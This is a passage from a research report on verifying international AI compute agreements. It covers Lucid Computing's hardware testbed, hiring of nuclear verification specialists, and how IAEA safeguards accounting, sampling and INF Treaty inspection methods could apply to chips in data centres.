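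Lucid Computing, a startup that builds verification technology, wants outsiders to attack that technology. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside an unnamed government-funded research institute. The first set-up uses two modified servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to test claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded.

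In each server, a small controller starts before the main computer, checks the other components' firmware and signs readings of power use. Protected areas of the processors sign a record of the software and the model. A programmable network card enforces limits on traffic and records measurements of it without keeping its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs, then issues a receipt cryptographically linked to the previous one.

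The institute's red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, writes its own test plan and does not show it to Lucid in advance. The team will try to replace firmware, forge the processors' signatures, fake power readings, hide network traffic and physically tamper with the equipment. Lucid's targets are to estimate compute from power use with an error of no more than 10% against benchmarks, detect any unauthorised movement of the chips, and fix every serious vulnerability the tests uncover. Both sides agree on a publication protocol before testing starts so that Lucid cannot suppress an unfavourable result.

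This division of labour is sensible, and a nuclear laboratory scientist would probably find it familiar. But sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier data centre uses. Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust processors to attest to their own contents.

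Lucid also quotes a progress report by Amodo that shows where labour is short. The algorithms have advanced well, but Amodo rates four areas as "not on track": the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Nobody has started red-teaming recomputation. Of these tasks, checking installations and auditing sites are the most like a nuclear inspector's job, yet Amodo doesn't ask for experience of either in any of its advertisements.

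Lucid's posts do not describe its staff's earlier careers, so it is unclear whether any came from the nuclear field. The company also offers two ways to take part without being hired. Its co-founder Kristian Rönn mentors researchers through MATS, and MATS's *Lucid Computing* lists projects on checking AI workloads, attacking protected chips, proving where chips are and making compute rules enforceable. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free access to a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. The site has one cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee access to AI chips. This could be a cheap way for a laboratory scientist with a salary elsewhere to test a sensor on real data centre equipment.

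### AI laboratories and government bodies

People who work on verification inside AI companies are much harder to identify. No source consulted for this report describes a compute verification team at an AI laboratory, or a nuclear specialist who joined one. This is weak evidence that there are none, since a company could give such work to its security or hardware staff without announcing it.

Searching by job title can also mislead. OpenAI's *Design Verification, Forward Deployed Engineering* is a job on a team that helps semiconductor companies use AI to design chips. "Verification" there means testing that a chip design works as intended, not checking whether a company or country is keeping an agreement. A keyword count of vacancies would include many jobs like this.

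Governments are involved in the field mainly as possible funders and customers. Amodo says it talks to governments and AI developers and supports those interested in verification. The clearest example of government-funded labour is the staff of the institute that hosts Lucid's test site, who will plan and carry out the attacks. Their work is security research, though, and Lucid does not say whether any of them has a nuclear background.

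The US government still pays for nuclear treaty expertise. In June 2026, Effective Altruism's job board listed an ANSER job for a nuclear treaties expert to advise the US Air Force. The job required at least 15 years' experience of nuclear arms control treaties and an active top-secret clearance, and its duties included preparing Air Force staff for treaty verification. A veteran who qualified could use all of that experience in a nuclear job at a time when AI employers were hardly asking for it.

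### Whom the Berkeley workshop wanted

The clearest request for nuclear veterans comes from a workshop report, Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. It describes a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, where about 40 people met to plan verification technology and the field around it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, initiated the meeting. The participants included independent researchers and people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits. Cankaya does not mention anyone from governments or national laboratories, but he gives no attendance list, so a retired inspector may have attended.

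The report is undated and places the workshop in the previous week. But Cankaya mentions that his team planned to publish a more technical piece on network taps that month. His note on secure taps fits the description and was last updated in April 2026. If it is the same piece, the workshop probably took place in early 2026, and no later than April. It could have been in an earlier month, because the note may have been updated some time after it was first published.

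Participants mostly agreed on a first version of the system, broadly similar to Cankaya's own design. They discussed whether to build demonstration taps from FPGAs, which are more secure, or from network cards with their own processors, which are easier to experiment with. They also discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers. Cankaya says mainland China has hardly any community working on AI verification for treaties. He considers the whole field tiny and short of talent and money.

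One breakout session was about where to find people. Cankaya's report ends with a list of 21 kinds of people or organisations to recruit, counting each item once. Ten are in engineering and science, including FPGA and data centre network engineers, cryptographers, optical chip specialists and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. Four are in business, four in policy and diplomacy, and three in funding and operations.

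"Arms control and treaty verification veterans" are one of four policy entries on Cankaya's list, alongside diplomats, technology policy researchers and people who know Chinese AI. Cankaya does not explain what the veterans would do. The grouping suggests he had negotiators and treaty officials in mind more than the scientists who design monitoring equipment. Those scientists might fit under analog electronics or hardware security, but he does not say so. The list has no entry for safeguards inspectors or material accountants.

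The list is also an appeal to readers, with an email address and no salaries. Job advertisements are a better test of demand because an employer has to decide what it will pay for. Besides those from MIRI and Amodo, four are useful here:

- IAPS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) was for a post in AI compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Hardware for international verification was one topic among several, along with Chinese chipmaking and possible export controls on remote access to chips.
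- INHR's *International AI & Nuclear Safety Specialist* (2025) favoured applicants with published research in fields that included nuclear safety and non-proliferation. Knowledge of arms control treaties, government experience and Russian or Chinese were also welcome.
- In August 2026, Effective Altruism's job board described an opening for a technical lead on AI verification to support international coordination. The person would turn ideas into prototypes, manage engineers and explain technical choices to policymakers. The description was machine-written, and the employer's own wording may differ.
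- Built In's *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)*, from September 2026, invites expressions of interest from people with achievements in engineering, policy, cybersecurity, auditing, standards or programme management. Formal credentials matter less to AVERI than impact that it can verify.

The table compares the Berkeley list with these advertisements.

| Experience | On the Berkeley list | In the advertisements |
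|---|---|---|
| Chips, firmware and electronics | Several specialities | Amodo Design; technical lead on the Effective Altruism board |
| Security or cryptography | Yes | The same technical lead; AVERI, via Built In |
| Machine learning engineering | Yes | Amodo Design |
| Technology or AI policy | Yes | MIRI; IAPS; AVERI; Amodo |
| Auditing and standards | No | AVERI |
| Sales and venture capital | Yes | None |
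| Arms control or non-proliferation | Treaty verification veterans | INHR only |

INHR preferred candidates with nuclear knowledge but did not require it. The post combined AI with nuclear safety, which is different from checking what happens in a data centre. In this small set of advertisements, no employer hiring for compute verification asked for experience in safeguards, in treaty inspection or at a weapons laboratory.

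It is easier to explain why these organisations hired engineers than why they did not hire nuclear safeguards veterans. A firm with a rack of chips needs someone to make the tap work this month, whereas there is no treaty for inspectors to verify. Amodo's general application and AVERI's open call are broad enough for a nuclear specialist to apply, but neither employer explains how inspection or treaty experience would help, so applicants would have to make that case themselves.

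### Political interest and hiring in 2026

Employers were already recruiting before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, in which AI developers asked for government support. Amodo's general advertisement for verification staff had appeared more than two weeks earlier, and MIRI and IAPS had advertised related posts in 2025. The letter gave Amodo a strong argument for its work, and Amodo opens its case for verification with it.

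The August opening for a technical lead came after the letter, and whoever was hired would help expand the employer's own verification capacity. AVERI's call followed in September. The timing is consistent with rising demand, but a few advertisements cannot show how much demand rose or whether the letter was the cause. The skills sought hardly changed, with engineering and cybersecurity listed again but not experience of nuclear inspections.

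Pressure from AI companies and governments also raised political interest, according to two Washington policy researchers in an undated Center for Humane Technology interview, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all supported having the option of a global slowdown. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who co-wrote the Oxford report, points to a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump said afterwards that cooperation on safeguards was possible, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol between the two countries.

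Egan argues that researchers should have the technology ready before governments agree on exactly what to restrict, because the risks and the politics are uncertain. Fist adds that much of the same technology could serve an agreement against criminal misuse or one to slow AI development. If funders follow this advice, they will probably hire engineers first. Inspectors, negotiators and people who can run a monitoring organisation would become more valuable once governments had rules to check. By then, the engineers might have made design choices that an inspector would have questioned.

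Three developments in the autumn of 2026 could bring that moment closer: further talks between the United States and China, AI developers' promises to admit embedded outside evaluators, and the external auditors proposed in a voluntary White House accord. No source consulted here shows whether any of them has led employers to hire nuclear verification specialists. In early October they were only weeks old, hardly long enough for an employer to define a post and fill it. The evaluators and auditors may also need quite different skills, because testing a model's behaviour or reviewing a company's internal controls does not necessarily involve checking its compute. The companies could fill those posts with people from accountancy, cybersecurity or AI research.

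## Which safeguards skills carried over?

Open-source analysis is the only IAEA safeguards skill that a former IAEA employee has applied to actual data centres in published work, namely Krawec's satellite study. Researchers have proposed ways to adapt three other skills to AI verification: evaluating a whole state from several streams of information, accounting for an inventory, and sampling items to check. Nobody appears to have tried these on a working data centre, but in theory accounting and sampling suit chips very well, and in one respect better than they suit uranium.

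### Krawec's study of 24 tools

Krawec's paper, written after her ERA fellowship, is the most direct attempt to find out what carries over. She takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Critics usually reject that idea because the technologies differ, or because of doubts about enforcement and the role of states. Krawec thinks these critics consider only the organisation as a whole and overlook its working methods, several of which do not depend on measuring radioactivity. She therefore listed 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate states, with the purpose and technical specification of each, and looked for counterparts in model development and compute.

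She judged the counterparts by four kinds of feasibility:

- Technical feasibility is about how complex the tool would be to introduce.
- Institutional feasibility depends on whether several governments must cooperate or one party could act alone.
- Political feasibility depends on who would be interested, willing and able to use the tool.
- Temporal feasibility separates tools that could start within a year from those that would take years or decades.

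An appendix covers all 24 tools, and the body of the paper discusses three. Krawec rates the prospects of a public database of open-source information as high, those of voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium, and those of compulsory lists of data centre hardware as low.

The ratings are one author's judgement. In her method section, she gives no weights for combining the four criteria and mentions no second assessor. She did not try any of the tools on a data centre, and she lists building the database as future research.

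The ratings also measure how easily someone could start on a tool, not how likely the tool is to expose cheating. The database rates well because it requires nobody's consent. The hardware list would give an inspector much more to work with, but it rates badly because nobody has the power to demand one. A treaty that created an inspectorate with that power would remove the main reason for the low rating.

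### Open-source analysis

The high rating is based on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. According to Krawec, its software searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle and adds new items twice a day, including news reports, government publications, company announcements, social media posts and scientific articles. The software tags each item with the country, facility, author and stage of the fuel cycle, and AI scores each item by its predicted importance for safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard the items and correct wrong tags. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this work. The agency uses the collected items in its yearly review of each state's nuclear programme.

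Krawec proposes a public version for AI. It would hold announcements of new models, research papers, patent filings, company disclosures and information on shipments of computing hardware, all tagged by country, company, model and chip type. With the right funding, an independent research group could build it without waiting for a government or company to agree. She accepts that the coverage would be incomplete.

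Open-source analysts should need to change few of their habits. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists six kinds of open source: governments, nuclear operators and manufacturers, scientific and technical literature, trade records, satellite images and the media. All six have equivalents for data centres. An analyst would have to learn new vocabulary, such as the names of chips and cooling-system parts, but would still ask who published a claim, when, and whether anything independent supports it.

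The harder problem is finding something to check open sources against. The great majority of the information the IAEA uses comes from states and from its own activities, according to its glossary, and open sources supplement this. An IAEA analyst who reads about a new building at a nuclear site can check whether the state declared it. Most data centres have no such declaration, so an analyst often has to compare one public claim with another.

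Krawec's satellite study and her contribution to Epoch AI's data centre project come closest to showing that a safeguards skill carried over. But they concern buildings and capacity, and nobody has used them to judge whether a party was keeping to an agreement.

### Evaluating a whole state

At the IAEA, the open-source analyst's findings go to a State Evaluation Group, which works with three types of information defined by the agency: what the state provides, what the agency learns from its own activities in the field and at headquarters, and other relevant information, such as open sources or material from third parties. A third party might be another government that reports having refused an export. The group checks all of this for consistency, analyses the paths by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, and prepares a yearly plan of safeguards activities for that state.

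Krawec believes that this overlap makes the system work, because comparing the streams can expose a false statement in one of them. Suppose a government declares 10,000 chips at its only large data centre, and inspectors count 10,000. Trade records show that 14,000 chips of that type entered the country. The declaration is correct about the site and the inspectors counted properly, so only someone who compares the count with the trade records would know to ask about the other 4,000 chips. They may be in a warehouse, in university clusters or in a data centre that the government left out.

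AI researchers have already adopted the main idea, the IAEA's distinction between "correct" and "complete" declarations. Baker and colleagues found it in a literature review and used it as the starting point for their framework. They then assessed each possible method by its chance of detecting a violation quickly, its false alarms, its cost, its setup time, and how well it would preserve the prover's confidentiality and security.

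An experienced evaluator might add a procedure for handling inconsistencies. Cankaya left this open in his design for a data centre check and asked what the AI field could borrow. Part of an answer is in the IAEA's glossary, which distinguishes discrepancies from anomalies. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. It may have an innocent cause, such as a wrong entry, but if the agency cannot resolve the discrepancy, it may conclude that declared material is missing. An anomaly is more serious because it might result from diversion or prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. Examples include refused access, evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment, a significant gap in the inventory, and a question that remains open after follow-up.

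For states with the standard type of agreement, the agency also reports each inspection's results to the state, usually within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. The same steps could stop a broken server from turning into a diplomatic crisis. AI might need a shorter timetable, since a large training run can be over in a few months.

The weak point is the supply of declarations, and Krawec's medium rating applies here. Under the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states share information beyond their legal obligations, such as trade in uranium ore concentrates, shipping routes, or transactions too small to require a report. They can also report monthly or quarterly where an agreement requires only an annual report.

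For AI, Krawec imagines developers publishing summaries of their compute use, incident reports, results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and announcements of outside audits. They already publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks. She thinks companies might go further to avoid stricter laws, either under pressure from researchers and governments or through a consortium that agrees on common standards. She rates the idea medium because it needs no new regulator but depends entirely on whether companies are willing.

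Krawec partly acknowledges a gap in the comparison. Voluntary reports to the IAEA supplement compulsory ones, many of which inspectors can check, whereas a voluntary scheme for AI might have no formal body behind it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and the British system of voluntary testing. Under all three, officials relied on the compute figures that developers reported, and no jurisdiction had set up an independent technical means of checking them.

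Krawec recommends copying the IAEA's structure by building a verification system for AI around open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party activities such as inspections or compute monitoring. Until those third-party activities exist, however, an evaluator would mostly compare what companies choose to publish with what outsiders can find.

### Accounting for chips

A nuclear facility's Physical Inventory Listing itemises all the nuclear material in a defined area by type, quantity, location and form, and records any changes since the last report. Krawec's equivalent for data centres is a Hardware Inventory Report, which covers chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The operator would submit it privately, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA, because companies would be more willing to take part if their details stayed confidential. Krawec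 calls the idea conceptually sound but gives it a low rating because there is no central body that could compel anyone to report.

At the IAEA, the listing feeds into the material balance. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for" and calculates it for one area over one period. In plain words:

*missing = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count.*

Take an invented data centre that begins a quarter with 10,000 chips. It receives 2,000 and removes 500, so its books should show 11,500. At the end of the quarter the inspectors count 11,460:

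*10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 11,460 = 40.*

Forty chips are missing. The closing count then becomes the opening stock for the next quarter.

The meaning of this number depends on the material. The IAEA separates areas that hold countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from those that handle material in bulk, such as powders, gases and solutions. In an item area the result should be zero, and any other result points to a problem that needs investigation. A nonzero result is normal in a bulk area, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and processing adds uncertainty.

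The expected error varies widely by type of facility. The IAEA's standard values, as a share of the material in the balance, are 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plant that reprocesses plutonium, and 25% for a separate store of waste. For a balance of 1,000 kilograms of plutonium at a reprocessing plant, the expected error is 10 kilograms. An analyst who raises an alarm only at three times the expected error would ignore a gap of just under 30 kilograms, which is enough for several bombs. A diverter can exploit this by taking an amount too small to distinguish from measurement error.

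Chips avoid this problem because each chip is a separate object with its own identity. If the invented data centre's balance had the 0.2% error of an enrichment plant, the expected error on 11,500 chips would be 23. The gap of 40 would be less than twice that, so it would not be significant under a common statistical test. Instead, the analyst can treat even one missing chip as a real discrepancy. The cause could still be innocent, such as a clerical mistake or a faulty chip sent for repair without being recorded.

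Safeguards accountants would also know how operators can falsify a balance, such as by overstating removals. An operator could hide 40 missing chips by recording 540 chips as scrapped instead of 500. The IAEA warns of the same trick with nuclear material recorded as discarded, transferred to waste or lost. The remedy is to verify removals as carefully as stock, for example by watching the destruction of old chips or confirming that another site received them.

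The agency does something similar for transfers between facilities and countries. It matches each shipment with a receipt and regularly sends states a list of those that do not match. To do this for chips, an inspectorate would need records from manufacturers, dealers and data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of compute, with a chain of custody that follows chips from production to the organisations that use them. The paper aims to make it possible to halt dangerous training runs and does not present the registry as a material balance, but the registry would supply most of the entries for one.

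An operator with two sites could also cheat by moving chips from one to the other between inspections, so that inspectors count them twice. Some nuclear plants make this harder with "mailbox declarations". As the IAEA explains, the operator of a fuel factory might enter each day's receipts, shipments and material in process into a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can then compare what they find with what the operator has already declared. A data centre could log its chip movements in the same way. If inspectors visited both sites at once, the operator could not present the same chips at each and would have to account for any that were missing.

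Finally, an operator can leave the records unchanged and fill the empty slots with dummies. The inspectors would count 11,500 objects, and the balance would come to zero. They would find the dummies only by examining individual chips.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip in a large data centre would take a long time, so inspectors would choose a random sample. Let *N* be the number of chips, *d* the number that are false, and *β* the chance the inspectors will accept of missing all the false ones. If they check *n* chips, each false one has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all *d* of them escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself *d* times. Setting the result equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives

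*n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)).*

Inspectors sampling from 10,000 chips need to check about 295 to keep the chance of missing every false chip to 5% if 100 are false, and about 2,590 if only 10 are false.

The IAEA's glossary gives the same formula, with the answer rounded up, as the agency's basic method for choosing sample sizes. The agency has used it for decades. The IAEA (1982) explained the reasoning in a volume of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, which also gave a closer approximation. For the data centre with 100 false chips, the closer approximation gives 294 checks, and the simpler formula gives 296 after rounding up. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, a paper on the agency's statistical methods, reports that the simpler formula overestimates the sample size by at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

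The IAEA commonly plans for a detection chance of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. The table applies the IAEA's formula to 10,000 chips and adds a 95% level.

| Desired chance of finding a false chip | 10 false | 100 false | 1,000 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 221 checks | 23 | 3 |
| 50% (medium) | 670 | 70 | 7 |
| 90% (high) | 2,057 | 228 | 23 |
| 95% | 2,589 | 296 | 30 |

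Repeated visits raise the inspectors' chance of finding false chips. If the chips stay in place and the inspectors draw a new sample each time, five visits with a 20% chance each give them about a 67% chance of finding at least one.

These statistics are not specific to nuclear work. Cankaya uses a close variant of the formula to sample records of network traffic, and he could have found it in a statistics textbook. Safeguards specialists add practice in choosing the formula's inputs.

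The most important input is *d*, the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to falsify. IAEA planners calculate it by dividing a goal amount, the quantity of material whose loss they must be able to detect, by the average amount in each item. Nobody has agreed on a goal amount for chips, and the choice greatly affects the workload. If governments only needed to detect a loss of 1,000 or more chips, 30 checks in a data centre with 10,000 chips would give a 95% chance of detection. To detect a loss of 10 with the same probability, inspectors would have to check more than a quarter of the chips.

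Unlike with Cankaya's records, the number of checks needed also grows with the total, because a goal amount is a fixed quantity, not a fixed share. Inspectors looking for 100 false chips would need 2,952 checks in a data centre with 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in one with 10,000.

More powerful chips would also increase the number that inspectors must check. Suppose the goal amount is the computing power of 1,000 present-day chips, and a new generation is ten times as powerful. A cheat would then need to divert only 100 new chips, and the sample in the smaller data centre would rise from 30 to 296. An inspectorate would have to revise its plans with each generation of hardware. It should also sample old and new chips separately, much as nuclear inspectors divide material into groups with similar properties before sampling.

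The other decision is what counts as a check. In the routine in the IAEA's manual, inspectors pick items at random from the facility's list, find them, check the calculations behind the recorded figures and perform a quick test, which can be as simple as tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should. A single false item counts as detection, and the agency must then decide what to do. A cheat who knows to expect only quick tests will falsify items just slightly enough to pass them, so the inspectors also measure some of the items more precisely.

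In a data centre, the quick test might be to find a chip by its serial number and confirm that it responds. This would expose an empty slot or a crude dummy but might miss an older chip with a forged identity. To detect that, inspectors would need to run a demanding calculation on the chip or take it to a bench. The sample sizes in the table assume that every check on a false chip exposes it. If only half of those checks did, 296 checks among 10,000 chips with 100 false ones would give a detection chance of about 77% instead of 95%. Measuring how often the test exposes a false chip would not require a treaty and would be a good first experiment for a former inspector with access to a test site.

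### Undeclared sites and unknown computations

Even a perfect count covers only the sites a state declares. A state could declare every chip in ten data centres and keep an eleventh secret, and the accounts for the ten would still balance.

Accounting helps a little with secret sites if it starts at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats tracking AI chips as part of verifying where compute is. Because there are few manufacturers, an inspectorate could compare the number of chips produced with the number in declared data centres or on lists of destroyed equipment. The difference would be the number of chips unaccounted for.

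The opening inventory would be harder to establish for chips than for nuclear material. When a standard safeguards agreement enters into force, the state has to send the IAEA a report of all its nuclear material, and the agency builds its inventory from that report and its own checks. A compute agreement would begin after years in which chips had been sold, resold and smuggled. If a government hid some of them in its first declaration, its accounts would be wrong from the start, and finding the error would take evidence other than later balances.

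That evidence would have to come from open-source and intelligence work. Ansari notes that infrared sensors can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But heat and electricity use do not by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so an analyst who found the data centre would still need to find out what it was computing.

The same uncertainty remains at a declared site. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to the whole IAEA comparison on these grounds. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of material, and they do not need to be as capable as the people they inspect. The paper argues that inspectors have nothing equivalent to measure for AI capabilities. This is a good objection to treating a chip count as a check on AI models, but not to counting chips. An enrichment plant that makes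 weapons-grade uranium may leave particles that a laboratory can identify from a cotton swab, whereas a chip count provides no similar evidence of what the chips computed.

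## Which arms control and laboratory skills carried over?

As far as public sources show, nobody who built monitoring equipment for a nuclear treaty, or inspected a rival's weapons, has since designed or tested a check for AI data centres. Nuclear specialists have so far advised on drafting rules and preparing for talks, and have done some analysis of old treaties. Several of their practices would suit AI verification well, particularly the way inspectors watched the exits of a missile plant they could not enter. But AI engineers know these practices mostly from published accounts, and have begun to build some of the monitoring equipment themselves.

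### One measurement through a closed canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provides the clearest example of measuring one property while hiding others. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. A plant in Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar rail cars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so American inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres through a closed canister.

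Soviet negotiators themselves proposed that the Americans use imaging equipment at the gate. The agreed procedure had four steps:

1. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the gate, the plant declared whether it contained a missile.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, it could go.
3. If a rail car carried a missile, a cable pulled it through a building with a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. The inspectors used the image to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.
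4. Eight times a year, the inspectors could pick a missile and have the front of its canister opened. The missile stayed inside.

The last step is a form of random sampling. A plant manager who hid an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister could not know which canisters the inspectors would choose.

CargoScan revealed more than an information barrier would have, because the inspectors saw an X-ray image. To protect other secrets, the Soviets had to rely on rules about what the Americans could scan and record. An information barrier would have kept the image inside a sealed machine and shown only a light. For these two missiles, the light could have turned green for any second stage longer than 2.97 metres, halfway between the two lengths, provided the machine's error was well under 10 centimetres.

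Neutron detectors, a simpler instrument, came closer to this ideal. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed them for the INF Treaty in the late 1980s, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) reports that inspectors used neutron readings to tell SS-20s from SS-25s. Under New START, inspectors used such detectors to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. This is a narrow question, and the treaty specified the equipment for answering it. Sandia designed, tested and delivered a new version about three decades after the first, and inspectors took it to Russia.

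The matching task in AI is to confirm one fact about a computation, for example that it used an approved model, without revealing the model or the user's data. No instrument can detect such a fact from outside the computation, so an information barrier for AI has to process the secret data itself.

The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this on a small scale, according to the law and security publication Lawfare. They showed how each party could inspect code before anyone ran it on private data from several organisations. Lawfare argues for this method because people remember what they see, whereas programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires. That is an advantage over a human inspector, but the parties must also believe that the machine is running the code they inspected, and the three organisations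 were not adversaries. Cankaya's proposed cluster is meant for adversaries, but nobody has built it.

None of the sources consulted here connects a nuclear specialist with either project, but AI researchers do know of the Votkinsk case. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses it as a model for checking racks of computers. The post says the inspections lasted two decades, but the treaty allowed them for at most 13 years.

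Votkinsk's technology moved into one other field. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes an X-ray system for inspecting cargo at the port of Tacoma, Washington, as a direct descendant of the one at Votkinsk. The port needed to see inside closed metal containers, so the physics was the same. A network tap does a similar job to CargoScan, but an X-ray engineer would have to learn a different technology to build one.

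### Proving that nobody has altered the equipment

Once monitoring equipment is on a rival's site, the verifier has to worry that the host has altered it, and the host has to worry that the verifier has hidden a spying device inside. Specialists use "authentication" to mean proving that a device is genuine and unaltered. The INF Treaty let the inspecting side use data authentication devices and forbade the host to interfere with installed equipment.

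Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's work is the closest technical match to this part of AI verification. Its recent work in this area has concentrated on protecting the sensors used to verify nuclear treaties, according to the lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*. The US nuclear security agency has paid for most of it. The publications include a December 2025 article by Jayson Vavrek and colleagues on detecting tampering through differential fuzz testing, and a January 2026 paper on applying the method to gamma-ray detectors.

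Fuzz testing means feeding a device many random or unusual inputs to see how it reacts. In differential fuzz testing, engineers give the same inputs to two devices or programs and compare the results. For example, a verifier could keep one detector at home and install an identical one at a rival's site. If the two later respond to the same inputs with differences that ordinary noise cannot explain, someone may have tampered with the installed one.

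A network tap should be easier to test this way than a radiation detector. Two good radiation detectors give slightly different readings, but two taps that hash the same data in the same blocks should produce identical hashes, so a single mismatch would need an explanation.

Random inputs are unlikely to reveal a well-hidden back door, however. If a saboteur alters a tap to misbehave only when it receives one particular 64-bit string, out of about 18 billion billion possible strings, a billion random tries would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it. A verifier would also need to examine the hardware, or let each side pick devices at random from a common batch, install some and take others apart.

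AI engineers could learn fuzz testing from computer security, where it originated. Berkeley's researchers would add experience of applying it to a sensor whose host may want false readings. Sean Peisert, who co-wrote the January paper, also co-led a project on detecting intrusions with Byzantine fault tolerance, a way for a group of computers to reach a sound decision even if some are faulty or send false information. Cankaya's cluster has a related problem when its computers disagree. The lab describes the sensor research as nuclear work, and no source found for this report shows its researchers applying it to AI data centres.

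Even good equipment can fail to create confidence if people disagree about who may test it. The United States and the United Kingdom learned this in a 2010–2011 exercise in which some participants played a host country dismantling its warheads and others played the monitors verifying the dismantlement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a later review by Danielle Hauck and Iain Russell, which Los Alamos published in 2016.

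The monitors expected to authenticate equipment as they saw fit, without explaining why they wanted a test or rejected a device. The hosts reasonably expected an equal say, because poor authentication could lead the monitors to conclude wrongly that the host had failed to comply. But the monitors found the hosts' requests for explanations "intrusive and controlling". When the monitors refused to explain, the hosts began to doubt that they wanted to cooperate at all.

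These were allies playing roles, and a real host and monitor would start with less goodwill. The same dispute could easily arise over AI equipment. Lucid lets its red team keep the test plan secret, but a government hosting a foreign tap might not accept secret tests on equipment in its own data centre, especially if a failed test could lead to an accusation. The two sides could agree beforehand which tests need an explanation, who may be present, and how the host can challenge a result. People who have taken part in such exercises would be well placed to draft these rules, but there is no sign that anyone has asked them to.

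### Gates, escorts and seals

Controlled access, often called managed access, lets inspectors see enough of a secret site to answer an agreed question. At Votkinsk, the Americans could patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watch what came out, but they could not go inside. The treaty made this practical by limiting the exits. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one gate, with no more than one road and one railway line. The plant could have only two other exits, each with sensors.

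The same principle would help with a data centre. Before designing taps, the parties could agree that all traffic must leave through a few declared cables, then tap those and check regularly for others. Cankaya proposes something close to this. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty's inspectors could let small vehicles pass, whereas an AI verifier could not safely ignore small messages. Software can send a large file out in thousands of small pieces over weeks.

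Other treaties controlled what inspectors could see inside a site. Under *Annex 1*, part of a treaty's rules on inspecting intercontinental missile launchers, the host opens the door of a silo it has declared empty, and the inspectors look in from a place their escort chooses. If they cannot tell from outside whether a road-mobile launcher is empty, they may look through a maintenance hatch. In short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty, if a covered object was large enough to be a banned missile, the host had to show that it was not, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object.

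This would work quite well for a data centre that also holds secret equipment unrelated to the agreement. The host might keep some racks covered but show that they drew too little power to run the restricted chips, or let an inspector look at them from one side. AI engineers would have to decide which of these demonstrations a cheating host could fake. Nuclear inspectors could contribute a graduated series of requests, from viewing the outside of a rack to partly opening it, so that a first refusal need not end the inspection.

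Seals and custody records protect an object when no inspector is watching it, and the verifier's own equipment needs the same care. When the Soviet Union flew monitoring booths to Utah for inspections at a rocket motor plant, American officials examined the booths at the airport before they went to the site. American supplies for Votkinsk had to appear on official lists and pass a check in Moscow.

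A network tap would need a similar record from the factory to the data centre, and a seal once it was in place. Amodo rates assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track", so this is one of the better opportunities for someone who has designed seals. In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker suggests checking that verification features are present and intact on AI chips by adapting inspection methods that states have already accepted, and he proposes at least three layers of defence. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips in data centres would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear nonproliferation, provided the rules cover only AI development that needs a lot of compute. Baker is an AI researcher, and his proposal still needs a trial.

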